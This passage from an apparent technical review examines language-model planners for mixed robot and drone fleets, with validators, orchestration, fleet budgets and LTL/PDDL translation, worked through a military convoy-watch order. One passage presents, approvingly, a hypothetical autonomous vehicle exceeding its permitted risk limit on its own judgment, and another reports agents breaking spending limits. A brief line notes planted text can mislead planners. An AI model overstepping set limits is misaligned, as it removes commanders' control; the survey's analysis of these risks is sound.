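The system also has to decide which events matter. In *LLM-Based Generalizable Hierarchical Task Planning and Execution for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (Borate, Rai and colleagues, 2025), language models assigned to the individual robots make this decision. In one experiment, a four-legged robot was carrying an object when an experimenter knocked it off. The robots reported this to a central model, which sent a wheeled robot with an arm to pick the object up. The arm was too short to reach the back of a standing robot, so the new plan had the four-legged robot sit down first. Afterward, both robots returned to their original tasks. This worked in nine of ten trials, and in the tenth the model put the steps in the wrong order. When the experimenters threw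 an unrelated object in front of a robot, the system ignored it.

In another test, a ball fell outside the box meant to catch it, and none of the robots could pick it up. At the central model's request, the human put it back, and the robots completed the delivery in all five trials. Requesting help in such cases is useful, but it requires a person close enough to give it.

### Blocked routes

When a route is blocked, a planner needs an exact description of what failed. *EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the navigation software adds a formal statement such as "route-blocked" to the planning problem, so the next plan can't use that route. A validator checks each plan the language model proposes and identifies the action that would fail and its unmet condition.

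This kind of feedback raised the model's success rate on 300 block-stacking problems, a standard test of planning, from 86.7% with one attempt to 99.7% with up to ten revisions. The researchers also had the software breed and select among many competing plans, but that seems to matter less for success. On a harder version of the test, with misleading names for everything, repeatedly repairing one plan solved 88 of 100 problems. Two runs of the method that bred competing plans solved 82 and 74, although its plans were shorter.

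Results with simulated robots were weaker. A robot completed four of five missions to find an object and three of five missions to find and inspect objects that nobody had listed in advance. Every plan it received was valid. The missions failed because the navigation software couldn't get the robot to the planned location.

Replanning with a language model can also be slow. In the find-and-inspect missions, each recovery took 50 to 80 seconds. In two trials with a real robot in an office, the robot stood still for 18 seconds while the model revised its plan. Nukapotula and colleagues therefore left urgent reactions to simpler software, which redirected the robot about a fifth of a second after a person came too close. They used a conventional planner for some of the simulated runs, and it typically found a new route in about a tenth of a second. There is little reason to wait for a language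 model if the vehicles only need to choose among known roads.

Language models are more useful when the conventional software has no options left. *PIVOT* (2026) describes a ground robot that normally avoids anything its sensors classify as an obstacle. When that leaves no route, a model that interprets images reassesses the blocked terrain and reopens places that look easy enough to cross. If the planner still finds no route, the robot asks a human.

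Park, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Agentic Recovery for UAV Autonomy with a Persistent Mission Runtime*, studied when a stuck drone should call for such help. Their drone flew with its own software and could consult a remote language model, which chose from a fixed list of recovery moves. The drone's software checked the choice before acting on it. They simulated 40 difficult flights, with dead ends and blocked passages, under each of five policies:

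| When the drone consults the model | Successful flights | Average calls per flight |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2 of 40 | 0 |
| Once | 30 of 40 | 1.0 |
| At regular intervals | 25 of 40 | 3.0 |
| When a hand-written rule says so | 39 of 40 | 1.2 |
| When a trained estimate says it will help | 38 of 40 | 1.0 |

Regular calls to the language model did worse than a single call. The remote service failed nine times with regular calls and twice with a single one, and any such failure disqualified the flight under the scoring rules. The language model was useful, but an expert's hand-written rule for timing the calls worked about as well as the trained estimate, which used slightly fewer calls. One well-timed call is close to ideal for a commander who wants little radio traffic.

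### Lost vehicles

Conventional methods already handle some vehicle losses well. In *Market-Based Replanning for Safety-Critical UAV Swarms in Search and Rescue Missions*, Giacomossi, Haglund and colleagues (2026) simulated eight drones searching an area divided into 64 squares. The drones, which used no language model, bid for squares based on distance, and when one failed, the others took over its squares. With a quarter of the drones degraded, 93% of missions still succeeded.

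*Planning for Mission Efficiency, Robustness, and Resilience for Unmanned Autonomous Systems* (2026) compares ways to plan drone routes over ground where an enemy may destroy drones. In that comparison, routes with some overlap, so that one drone can cover for another, gave a better chance of seeing the whole area than the most efficient routes did. Changing the routes after a loss improved that chance further.

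Both methods start with an exact goal, covering every part of an area, but the example order has none. If quadcopter A crashes at 1650, an auction can reassign its stretch of road to quadcopter B. B could then watch the whole road with gaps, or watch only the part the convoy hasn't passed yet. The second option probably serves the order's purpose better, and a language model could infer that from the words "so the convoy can reach the bridge". An auction could select that option only if someone had already expressed the purpose as a number it could use.

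It is too early to rely on a model to check its plan and replan when the plan fails. *MultiUAV-Plat* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated test of 1,500 written tasks for groups of drones. The model receives only what its drones can observe, and hidden checks determine whether it has completed each task. A system with separate stages for observing, planning, acting and verifying passed 57.9% of the tasks, nearly double the 30.6% passed by a simpler system that alternates between reasoning and acting.

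### A valid plan can still be the wrong plan

A validator checks whether the vehicles can carry out a plan, not whether the plan is what the commander meant. In *Taking Flight with Dialogue* (2025), several models produced valid flight commands 100% of the time, yet the best combination of models completed only 40% of its missions.

For the example order, a validator like SPINE's, with battery limits added, would reject a plan that kept a quadcopter up for 90 minutes or sent the ground robot to a place that isn't on the map. It would accept a plan in which both quadcopters watch for the convoy on the north road when the convoy is coming from the south, one that starts the watch at 1800, or one that avoids all flight within a kilometer of the clinic, because the vehicles could carry out any of these plans. An adversary can also mislead the planner by planting text where it will read it, and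 the resulting plan may pass the same checks.

Engineers can add rules about meaning, such as one that no vehicle may stop in front of the clinic, and the validator will enforce them. But a person must first foresee the problem and put that part of the commander's intent into formal terms, which is the work that language models were supposed to save.

*As You Wish* (2026), a project on planning for farm robots, also tries to automate this work. A language model generates formal conditions for the mission alongside the plan, and an independent model replaces the human checker. This should catch many careless mistakes, but it is less convincing for ambiguous orders, because models trained on much the same text may well misread a sentence in the same way. If both place the convoy on the north road by mistake, the check will miss the error.

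Replanning raises a harder problem, because a new plan may need to break a limit that made sense for the old one. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes a hypothetical ground vehicle on a mission to save a life, told to stay under cover and avoid delay. It loses radio contact and takes a detour that exceeds its permitted level of risk, because the detour serves the mission. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it. The scenario illustrates a concept and was not a test of any machine, but good subordinates do make such choices. A safety service like the one in PEACE would have blocked the detour if its rules had included the risk limit.

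The fallen tree could force the same choice. Suppose the quickest way to look for another road is to fly quadcopter B over the village. The validator will stop the flight only if it has a rule against flying over houses. The commander's order doesn't settle whether the flight is allowed, and by 1700 there may be little time to ask.

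## Dividing one order among several vehicles

A planner for several vehicles has to decide which vehicle does each task and how their plans fit together, as well as what to do and in what order. Developers call software that does this for a mixed fleet an orchestrator, and the Defense Innovation Unit's prize competition is for software of this kind. Using a fleet also introduces a new type of error, in which each vehicle's plan can pass its own checks while the plans together fail to carry out the order.

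### What a fleet adds

Dispatching a fleet requires deciding which vehicle does each task, when, along which route and with what share of limited resources. Han and colleagues stress that these decisions depend on one another. In the example order, giving quadcopter B the second half of the watch determines when it has to take off and which drone is free to look for a detour if a tree falls at 1700.

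Matching tasks to vehicles is largely a calculation, which conventional software does well. Ravichandran, Cladera and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneous Robot Collaboration in Unstructured Environments with Grounded Generative Intelligence*, extended the SPINE planner to mixed teams. In their system, SPINE-HT, a language model turns a short order into subtasks and marks which ones must wait for others. After a validator has checked the subtasks, an optimization program assigns those that are ready:

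    minimize the sum of C(r,t) × X(r,t) over all robots r and tasks t

X(r,t) is 1 if robot r gets task t and 0 otherwise. Each robot gets one task, which may be to stay idle, and no two robots get the same task. C(r,t) is the distance the robot would have to travel. It should be infinite if the robot can't do the task, but the researchers used 1,000. That works on a small site. If the distances are in meters, though, a capable robot more than a kilometer away would rank below one that can't do the task.

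When the language model assigned the robots itself, the share of correct assignments over six missions fell from 90% to 80% because the model did not account for distance, but all six missions still succeeded. In 16 real missions with two to four robots, the full system succeeded in 14 and needed 15% more subtasks than an expert's plan. In simulation, it succeeded in 22 of 24 missions, compared with 10 for *COHERENT* (2024), in which a central language model both divides and allocates the work.

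Timing is harder with several vehicles because one vehicle's task may depend on another's. In one SPINE-HT mission, two robots searched for a chemical container in parallel, and a third delivered a containment package once they had found it. The example order has a similar dependency at 1720, when quadcopter B relieves quadcopter A. If B takes off at 1720 instead of arriving then, neither drone watches the road while B flies out, even though both stay within their battery limits.

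The vehicles also have different information. *Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams via Partial Delegation* (Mendoza, Tuck et al., 2026) gives the example of a drone that spots a person from far away and a ground robot that later finds someone in a pink shirt in a slightly different place. The orchestrator must determine whether they are the same person. A drone can also miss people and report an area as clear, which makes the rest of the team less likely to go back there. For a convoy, a false "clear" could be worse than no report.

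### One central model or one on each vehicle

With a central orchestrator, one model receives the whole order and every vehicle's reports. In a distributed design, each vehicle has its own model, and the models exchange messages or submit their plans to a common check. *Verifier-Mediated Multi-LLM Coordination for Multi-Robot Path Planning* (2026) describes a check in which each robot's model proposes a path and software compares every pair of paths. If two robots would come too close, the models receive the time and place of the conflict and plan again.

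Researchers disagree about whether planning should be central or distributed. Chen, Arkin and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models*, compared a central model, a distributed design and two hybrids on four kinds of task. A hybrid had the highest success rate on all four and handled larger teams better. *COHERENT* favors central planning because, in a dialogue between robots, the prompts grow with every robot and every round of conversation. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DynaHMRC*, argue against central planning because a central model has to process reports from the whole team and gets worse at picking out what matters as the team grows. In their system, each robot's model describes what its robot can do and may bid to lead. The models then elect a leader, which proposes how to divide the work. The researchers report that their system succeeded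 more often and in fewer steps than the systems they compared it with.

Both sides object to long prompts, which suggests that prompt length may matter more than the number of models. Mendoza and colleagues kept a central model and shortened its prompt. They simulated a city where robots had to escort people to safety as a fire spread. The model received a fresh summary of the situation each time instead of the full history. It also left wide-area search to a conventional program and chose only which drones that program would use.

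This version rescued 98% of the people. With the full history in the prompt, it rescued 83% and processed nearly three times as much text. When the model had to plan the search routes itself, it rescued 93% and needed about twice as many calls. Each version had only five runs, so the gap between 93% and 98% could be due to chance.

The experiment is also relevant to orders with no natural end, such as "watch the north road". An adaptation of the event-driven planner by Borate and colleagues rescued only 32.5% of the people, because its model repeatedly concluded that the team had seen every area once and could stop exploring. In the main system, adding the age of each observation to the prompt led the model to send drones back to areas they had already covered.

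A distributed design can work with small models. *HEROIC* (2026) describes a simulated air-ground team whose robots use models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and coordinate only in ordinary language. The drone chooses its own role based on how far away it could recognize the target, which the software calculates from the camera. That distance is 122 meters for a church but only 4 to 8 meters for a buried victim. The drone therefore joins the search when the target is the church, but takes on supporting jobs, such as guiding the ground robot, when the target is the victim.

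The example order involves only three vehicles, so a central model's prompt would stay fairly short. The better reason to put a model on each vehicle is that a central model can't redirect a vehicle it can't reach by radio.

### The Pennsylvania air-ground trials

Outdoor trials by the University of Pennsylvania and the Army Research Laboratory used a design between the two. In *Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments*, Cladera, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025) paired a quadcopter with a small wheeled robot. SPINE planned for the ground robot, which also sent the aircraft instructions on what to look for. The language model, GPT-4o, ran on a remote server that the robot reached through radio relays.

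A mission begins with a sentence from the operator, such as a request to check reports of construction around the eastern roads. For that request, the model inferred ten objects that would be evidence of construction, including cranes, bulldozers, scaffolding and hard hats. The ground robot sends the list to the aircraft, whose image-recognition software can search for objects named in ordinary words. As it flies, the aircraft maps roads and the objects it finds.

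The two vehicles don't need constant contact. After a set time, the aircraft stops exploring and searches for the ground robot, starting from the robot's last known position. When the radio signal is good enough, the aircraft sends its map and then resumes its route. Both vehicles use satellite positioning, so their maps line up. The aircraft's map is small because it is a network like SPINE's instead of an image. After a kilometer of flight, it took up 12 to 17 KB, compared with 530 to 699 KB for the image maps in the team's earlier work.

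The ground robot then plans on this map, and SPINE deletes any link that turns out to be blocked.

Cladera and colleagues tried seven orders. The ground robot carried out the first five alone, using a map made from satellite images. The last two were demonstrations with the aircraft.

| Order | Vehicles | Outcome | Ground robot's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check reported activity near the red houses | Ground robot | 1 of 3 runs succeeded | 1,200 m |
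| Inspect the black vehicle at the end of the driveway | Ground robot | 2 of 2 | 231 m |
| Check whether the bridge is blocked | Ground robot | 4 of 4 | 265 m |
| Look for activity near the gate | Ground robot | 1 of 1 | 132 m |
| Identify the parking lot 30 m east of the bridge | Ground robot | 1 of 1 | 450 m |
| Check reports of construction around the eastern roads | Both | Reported findings throughout; 90% of the time autonomous | About 760 m |
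| Search for people with the aircraft | Both | Found five people, missed one, one false report; 93% autonomous | 695 m |

The order deliberately gave the wrong location for the black vehicle, which stood at the beginning of the driveway. The robot drove to the end, found nothing, and went back to inspect vehicles it had passed. A system that only executed coordinates would have reported an empty driveway. In this small case, the model served the purpose of the order despite the mistake in its details.

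Two runs near the red houses failed. In one, leaves blew around the laser sensor and the robot lost track of its position. In the other, the robot lost its radio link and could no longer reach the language model. Neither failure came from misunderstanding the order. During the two joint demonstrations, a safety operator had to take over at curbs, puddles and potholes, and when buses or trucks passed. The aircraft's map sometimes marked buildings as roads.

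A separate test measured what the aircraft contributed. The order was to triage a chemical spill 100 meters away in a given direction, and the model had to infer that this meant finding barrels and people. Without a map, the ground robot failed all three runs. It succeeded in five of six runs with the aircraft's help, and in all three with a complete map made from satellite images. The improvement with the aircraft is large, though there were few runs. Most of the benefit came from the map, because the language model explored unknown ground poorly on its own.

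The operator could change the mission partway through. After the robot reported people at the red houses, the operator called it back to the start to hand over its data. If a new order involves other objects, the ground robot can send the aircraft the names of those objects to add to its search. In the search for people, the operator told the robot to look to the south and east to complement the aircraft's flight path.

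In that last instruction, a human divided the area between two vehicles. The aircraft flew a preset route to keep it away from unsafe areas, so the model could choose what the aircraft looked for but not where it flew. The operator also exchanged 21 messages with the system in 35 minutes during the construction mission, about one every 100 seconds. The trials are good evidence that vehicles can share inferred goals and findings, but weaker evidence that an officer could give a fleet one order and then attend to other work.

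### Three systems for fleets of drones

*TACOS* (Nazzari, Rubinacci and Lovera, 2025), from the Polytechnic University of Milan, controls larger groups of drones with two language models. The Coordinator turns the pilot's request into a list of tasks with an explanation, and the Supervisor assigns the drones their next tasks every few tens of seconds. If a drone fails, the Coordinator receives the unfinished tasks and writes a new plan. Both used gpt-oss, an openly available model from OpenAI.

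In simulation, TACOS controlled 6, 12 or 20 drones, with 50 runs for each fleet size. All runs of a simple takeoff order succeeded. In a search for a suspect hiding in a car, during which one drone failed, the full system succeeded more often than a version with a single model, which tended to repeat the same action with different drones. The full system also did better than a version that gave the Supervisor the task list without the explanation. That version often carried out tasks one at a time when drones could have done them in parallel. This is some evidence that it helps to pass on the reason for a task along with the task, as doctrine tells officers to do.

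Nazzari and colleagues also flew three real quadcopters in an indoor arena, where cameras tracked their positions. When told to find a lost dog, starting with the most likely places, TACOS sent the nearest drone to a park in all ten runs. When told to keep monitoring the dog and notify its owner, it sometimes left one drone with the dog and sometimes two. Either might be acceptable in this task, but a commander with two quadcopters would want to know in advance how many the system will assign.

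Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues (2026) tested reliability more directly in *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*. In their "Web of Drones", each drone has a machine-readable description of the data it can supply and the actions it can perform. A central model looks up these descriptions and controls the drones with tool calls. If the model tries to finish while a drone is still in the air, the surrounding software adds a reminder to the prompt.

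The researchers gave six models four missions with ten simulated drones and ran each combination ten times. These are the success rates of the four strongest models:

| Model | Cover an area, with a planning tool | Cover an area, without it | Form a star | Read sensors and decide whether to irrigate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.7 | 100% | 70% | 50% | 90% |
| GPT 5.2 | 20% | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 60% | 60% | 20% | 30% |
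| Grok 4.1 Fast | 70% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The two smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3 8B, did worse overall. The two columns use different standards for success, so GPT 5.2's much higher score without the planning tool doesn't necessarily mean it did better. With the tool, every drone had to reach its position, land and shut down. Without it, a run succeeded if at least one drone took off and landed inside the area and no drones collided. With the tool, GPT 5.2 often got its drones into position but failed to land them all.

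The irrigation results are more worrying. The rule was to irrigate if average humidity was below one threshold or average temperature was above another. GPT 5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 collected all the readings in 90% of runs but made the right decision in only 40%. Newer models would probably do better, but a rule this simple belongs in ordinary code anyway.

*UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) similarly leaves the geometry to a fixed program. An operator writes a sentence, for example that one of the houses might be on fire, and a model at the ground station picks up to 15 places to inspect on an old aerial map. The program then divides the places among the drones, starting with the farthest and giving each one to the drone whose round trip would be shortest with that place added. A small image-checking model for each drone then looks for the fire. In an earlier prototype,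 the language model wrote the dividing code itself, and one model rescaled the coordinates without any warning, which shifted every route.

The researchers tested Gemini 3.8 Flash with one to five drones, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Qwen 3.8 Max with three. All the tests were simulations without wind, obstacles or battery limits. The drones located the incident in 244 of 255 missions (95.7%), and the three models performed about equally well. In five of the failures, the model chose no place near the incident. In the other six, a drone flew over the incident but the image checker missed it. The operator also received 37 pictures in a typical mission, many of them false alarms.

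Flight time in seconds was roughly 332 + 174/N, where N is the number of drones. The 332 seconds are mostly the trip from the base and back, which every drone has to make, so even an unlimited number of drones would make the mission only about 1.5 times as fast as one drone.

SPINE-HT and UAV-SwarmAgent both use a language model to choose which tasks are worth doing and conventional software to assign each task to a vehicle. This is probably the right way to split the work.

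### Limits that belong to the whole fleet

The commander in the example order wants little radio traffic. Suppose the unit's procedures define this as at most 10 MB per vehicle and 24 MB for all three combined before 1800. Each vehicle plans to send 10 MB of pictures and reports. A validator that checks one vehicle at a time accepts all three plans, and the fleet sends 30 MB, 6 MB over the combined limit.

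Stricter checking of each vehicle against its own 10 MB limit would not catch this. The individual limits guarantee that the fleet stays within the total only if they add up to no more than that total, and here they add up to 30 MB. *Global Coherence* (2026) states more generally that AI agents cannot protect a shared budget by checking only their own use, because none of them can see the combined use.

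One remedy is a central ledger that approves each transmission against the fleet's total. The fleet can then use all 24 MB, but vehicles must contact the ledger before they send anything, and those requests add radio traffic too. Alternatively, the orchestrator can give each vehicle a fixed quota of 8 MB, which keeps the fleet within its total even if every link fails. But if quadcopter B needs 10 MB to show the commander a way around the fallen tree, it can't send that much, even if quadcopter A has sent almost nothing.

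*When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose* (2026) points to an old database solution to this problem, the demarcation protocol, in which each site has a local limit and contacts the others only when it needs to change that limit. In the example, B would ask A for 2 MB of its share, leaving limits of 6, 10 and 8 MB, which still add up to 24. A must lower its limit before B raises its own, or a lost message could let the fleet exceed the total. The exchange takes two short messages.

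Putting the limit in the prompt does not guarantee that language models will keep to it. In tests with a spending limit, *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose* found that language-model agents released plans over the limit in 15–30% of cases, usually by a small amount. Conventional software can add up the megabytes without error, but a person must first decide that "low" means 24 megabytes.

Some fleet-level errors don't involve a total. Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control*, examined plans for 20 simulated robots. Three of 13 saved plans sent an extra robot to collect a load already assigned to another, although each assignment was valid by itself. Tuzov and colleagues added a rule that removes the duplicate. The software applying this rule needs access to both assignments.

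In another run, the navigation software reported that all robots had arrived while one that the user had requested was still at its starting point. A replan had dropped that robot from the list, so the software checked only the others. Tuzov and colleagues recommend reporting separately which robots the user requested, which the plan included, which it skipped and which arrived.

The same thing could happen on the north road. If a replan drops quadcopter B after a fault, "all vehicles in position" can be true of the two that remain, even though no drone is over the road after 1720. A check for this order would have to confirm that at least one suitable vehicle is watching at every moment until the convoy is across, whichever vehicles are still on the list.

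## Language models and formal mission languages

A validator can keep vehicles away from the clinic entrance only after someone has stated that rule in exact terms. A formal specification states a whole mission in exact terms, so that software can check a plan against it or search for a plan that meets it. Few officers have the expertise to write one. Language models might write the specification for them, or plan directly from the order without one.

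### The example order in two formal languages

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes how true-or-false facts may change over time. It has the ordinary connectives ("and", "or", "not", "if... then") and adds operators such as G ("at every moment from now on"), F ("at some moment") and U ("until"). Part of the example order might become:

    road_watched U convoy_at_bridge

In plain English, this means "some vehicle is watching the north road at every moment until the convoy is at the bridge". Each name stands for a condition that other software must be able to check, for example from the vehicles' positions.

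The formula is stricter than the English because U also requires the convoy to arrive eventually, which the drones cannot bring about. Software that enforces this requirement may find no plan for the drones that guarantees success. A variant called "weak until" drops the requirement and is probably closer to what the commander means. The formula also omits the deadline, because plain LTL has no clock. An engineer can add a fact such as "after_1800", or use signal temporal logic, which attaches times to the operators.

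The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from 1998, divides a mission into two files. One lists the facts that can hold and the actions available, each with its preconditions and effects. A quadcopter might be able to observe a road, for instance, only if it is over that road and has charge left. The other file lists the actual vehicles and places, the starting situation and the goal:

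    (:goal (and (observing quadcopter-a north-road)
                (not (blocked clinic-entrance))))

In plain words, the goal is "when the plan ends, quadcopter A is observing the north road and nothing is blocking the clinic entrance". This goal covers only the final situation, so the ground robot could park across the entrance for an hour and move away just before the end. A later version of the language, PDDL3, can also express conditions that must hold during the plan.

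### Planning directly or writing for a solver

A language model can plan directly, turning the order into a list of tasks. It can also formalize the order by writing an LTL formula or PDDL files, and leave the planning to a solver, which is conventional software that searches for a sequence of actions that meets the specification. Every action in the solver's plan satisfies the preconditions in the files. If no plan exists, some solvers can prove it, whereas a language model may return a plausible plan that doesn't work.

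The drawback is that the files take work to prepare. *TESS* (2026), which describes a planning system that combines the two approaches, notes that conventional planners give strict guarantees but rely heavily on experts to describe the domain and the task.

### Intent as goals and constraints

In their study of the board game Risk, Tambwekar and colleagues used a much simpler representation, with goals such as "keep our troops close together" and constraints such as having no troops on a particular continent.

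They based their model on RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, which they adapted to choose among fixed answers instead of writing text. They trained it first on artificial examples built from sentence templates, then on the human ones. Its input was the player's description and troop placements. One copy of the model put each goal's score into one of five ranges, and another filled each of eight slots with a constraint from the list or left it empty. They compared the model with people and ChatGPT on 30 strategies kept out of the training data.

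| Interpreter | Goals correct, out of 6 | Constraints correct, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 2.76 | 5.53 |
| People | 1.87 | 4.28 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 2.10 | 3.80 |

The participants were 114 people recruited online and given a short tutorial, not staff officers. Even the best interpreter got fewer than half of the goals right, partly because players meant different things by the same score and a paragraph of text rarely makes that meaning clear. The interpreters' constraint scores probably overstate their accuracy slightly, since players filled only 5.6 of the eight slots on average and an interpreter could get credit for leaving the right number empty.

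The procedure also made the text easier to interpret than a real order. Players chose their goals and constraints from the list before writing, and the researchers encouraged them to mention those choices. When a player's text and choices disagreed, the researchers edited the answers to match. Tambwekar and colleagues did not have software play Risk using the extracted goals, so it is unclear whether getting 2.76 of six right is enough to act on.

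### What one added sentence does

*Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) compares direct planning with formalizing on two standard puzzles. In one, a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks. In the other, the planner moves through a house to find a coin. The paper then adds a constraint to each problem, usually one sentence of about 16 words. One constraint bans stacking a particular block on another. Another requires the arm to move the yellow block immediately after the red one.

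The researchers used four datasets: the two puzzles, a version of the block puzzle with 50 blocks, and another with nonsense words in place of all the names. The four formal languages were PDDL, PDDL3, LTL and code for a general-purpose logic solver. They tested four reasoning models and some models that don't reason at length before answering. A standard program checked each plan against a correct specification they had written.

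These are the success rates of two of the reasoning models, without and then with the added constraint:

| Puzzle | Method | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | Direct plan | 98% → 59% | 91% → 54% |
| Blocks | PDDL | 97% → 60% | 69% → 40% |
| House | Direct plan | 93% → 57% | 89% → 49% |
| House | PDDL | 90% → 52% | 65% → 26% |
| House | LTL | 97% → 36% | 100% → 44% |
| 50 blocks | Direct plan | 97% → 42% | 44% → 31% |
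| 50 blocks | PDDL | 72% → 29% | 48% → 13% |
| Nonsense names | Direct plan | 88% → 25% | 24% → 15% |
| Nonsense names | PDDL | 100% → 31% | 78% → 20% |

Adding a constraint often cut success by about half, whether the model planned directly or formalized the problem. Nonsense names hurt direct planning much more than formalizing, which suggests that direct planners were partly relying on having seen the puzzle in training. But formalizing lost most of that advantage when the constraint was added. Models made more syntax errors in PDDL3, even though it has special syntax for constraints.

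A short sentence, such as a ban on stacking one block on another, can require several changes in PDDL. The researchers' own solution makes three changes across two files. They declare a new fact, "do-not-stack", add a precondition to the stacking action that checks this fact, and list the forbidden pair in the starting situation. If a model misses any of these, the solver either stops with an error or returns a plan that ignores the rule.

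Some models did better when they first wrote the PDDL without the constraint and then edited it to add the constraint. Gemini 3 Flash solved 76% of the constrained block problems with this method and up to three attempts to repair errors, compared with 59% when it planned directly. Across the models, though, direct planning did better overall.

"Keep radio traffic low" is also a short constraint added to a task, but it is much vaguer than a ban on stacking block 1 on block 2.

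### Results from newer models

The most recent figures are considerably better, at least for translating single instructions. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) tested translation into LTL on three sets of instructions. The first contains errands for a robot among numbered places, such as visiting street 5 without ever entering parking lot 2. The second uses formulas whose structure differs from every training example. The third contains commands for a rover in a mine, such as placing an explosive charge and leaving the blast zone within 60 seconds. A translation counted as correct only if software confirmed it was logically equivalent to the reference formula.

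| Translator | Errands | Unfamiliar structures | Mine rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0% | 74.0% | 97.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.5% | 73.3% | 96.2% |
| The researchers' own translator | 80.0% | 66.3% | 95.4% |
| Best of 20 small, general-purpose models | 57.5% | 38.0% | 33.7% |

The researchers' own translator is a small classifier that picks answers from fixed options instead of writing text. For the errands and the mine rover, it answers a catalog of questions about the instruction, for example whether there is a place the robot must avoid, and which one. Ordinary code then assembles the answers into a formula. For this kind of translator, Schön and colleagues state a simple limit:

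    accuracy = P(E) × P(correct | E) ≤ P(E)

E is the event that the catalog can express the mission the user intended. The translator's accuracy can't exceed P(E), however good its language understanding is. The catalog for the errands could express 674 of the 678 reference formulas (99.4%), so the limit hardly mattered there. The same limit applies to any fixed form, including the list of Risk constraints and NELV's four-value patrol form. For orders like the example order, a low P(E) could be the main problem.

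The high scores for the mine rover come from a setting that experts had already formalized by fixing 36 facts the rover could refer to and 11 families of command. A language model had written the final wording of the test commands. Accuracy was much lower on unfamiliar structures, and that lower figure is probably a better guide to performance when an officer combines conditions in a new way.

Requirements in real software documents are messier. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, took 15 of them and asked six models to translate each one five times. GPT-5.2 was right on the first try 83% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 81% and Claude Opus 4.5 75%. Only two of the recorded errors were in syntax. Much more often, the formula left out part of the requirement (32 cases), defined a fact badly (29) or could be true even when the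 system violated the requirement (23). Under one requirement, only the person who started a call could talk, and everyone else could only listen. Many formulas covered only the talker or only the listeners.

Translation into PDDL shows a similar split between filling in a goal and building the whole description. Balyo and Chrpa (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, had six models translate goals that video game testers had written informally. All six were right more than 92% of the time, and their failures came from ambiguous language and limits in how the game's world was described. *PDDLCoder* (2026) presents a system that writes the planning files itself and runs tools to test and correct them. It produced workable plans for 89.6% of problems, compared with at most 74.5% for models that planned directly and 45.3% for earlier formalizing methods.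 This reverses the overall ranking that Huang and colleagues found, although the two studies used different problems.

According to *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (2026), existing tests make formalizing look more robust than it is because they tend to use small problems and sentences that match the PDDL almost one for one. An order like "watch the north road" doesn't match any set of facts and actions so neatly.

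Newer models have nearly closed the gap for clear instructions that use a predefined vocabulary, but not for unfamiliar combinations of conditions. The tests also provide little evidence about ambiguous orders, because each test needs a reference formula to count as the correct answer.

### Can common sense replace the formulas?

The results above support the claim that models might replace the specialists who write formal specifications, which is more modest than the claim that they might replace the specifications themselves. A unit could soon have a model draft its PDDL and ask a specialist only to review it.

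The case for dropping specifications altogether is that language models can handle wording and situations that nobody encoded. A model can recognize that a fallen tree matters to a convoy even if no catalog lists fallen trees. The SPINE paper, which describes an outdoor robot planner, argues that formal methods need the user to spell out the subtasks, and a user who asks why communications are down hasn't spelled out any. A solver can't make up for what is left out, so if its input files don't mention the convoy, its plan won't take the convoy into account.

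The case against is that direct planning gives up the only exact statement of the mission that a validator could check the plan against.

Formalizing keeps that statement, but the guarantee is limited. A solver can prove that a plan satisfies a formula, but not that the formula means what the commander meant, because the commander's meaning exists only in ordinary language and in the commander's head. *PDDLCoder* likewise describes its guarantees as relative to the generated files and dependent on those files being faithful to the task.

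### A correct proof for the wrong mission

Suppose a model infers from "keep radio traffic low" that the vehicles should transmit only to report danger, meaning a threat or a blocked road. The right formula is:

    G(transmit → danger)

Read aloud, it means "at every moment, if a vehicle is transmitting, there is danger to report". Now suppose the model writes the arrow the other way round:

    G(danger → transmit)

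This means "at every moment, if there is danger, a vehicle is transmitting". The reversed formula contains the same words as the original and looks about as sensible. But a quadcopter that streams video from takeoff to landing satisfies it, because the quadcopter is always transmitting when danger appears. A solver could choose that plan and correctly prove that it meets the specification whatever happens on the road, even though the plan would break the commander's limit on radio traffic from the first minute.

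Even with the arrow fixed, the specification needs both formulas, one to prevent chatter and one to require the warning. A quadcopter that never transmits satisfies the first formula, but the commander would get no warning of the fallen tree.

Models do make this kind of mistake. One of the requirements that Newcomb and Ochoa tested permitted manual override of a control mode except under two conditions, called EMCON and HERO. (EMCON is the military term for restrictions on emissions such as radio.) GPT-5 mini wrote a formula meaning that if the mode is active and neither condition holds, override is permitted. That much is correct, but the formula doesn't forbid override when one of the conditions holds, because in logic an "if... then" statement counts as true whenever its "if" part is false. The six models together made 30 attempts at this requirement, and only five were correct.

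Even a perfect translation of the example order would contain nothing about the clinic, and it would have to settle whether the convoy is on the north road or coming from the south. A model can use common sense to add what is missing, but some of its additions may be invented constraints, and the solver enforces the model's guesses and the commander's words equally.

### Reading the formula

Supporters of formal methods can reasonably reply that direct planning doesn't guarantee a correct translation either, and that it spreads the model's interpretation through a list of tasks. A formula puts that interpretation into a few lines that someone can inspect before the vehicles move, and a reviewer who knows logic could spot the reversed arrow in seconds.

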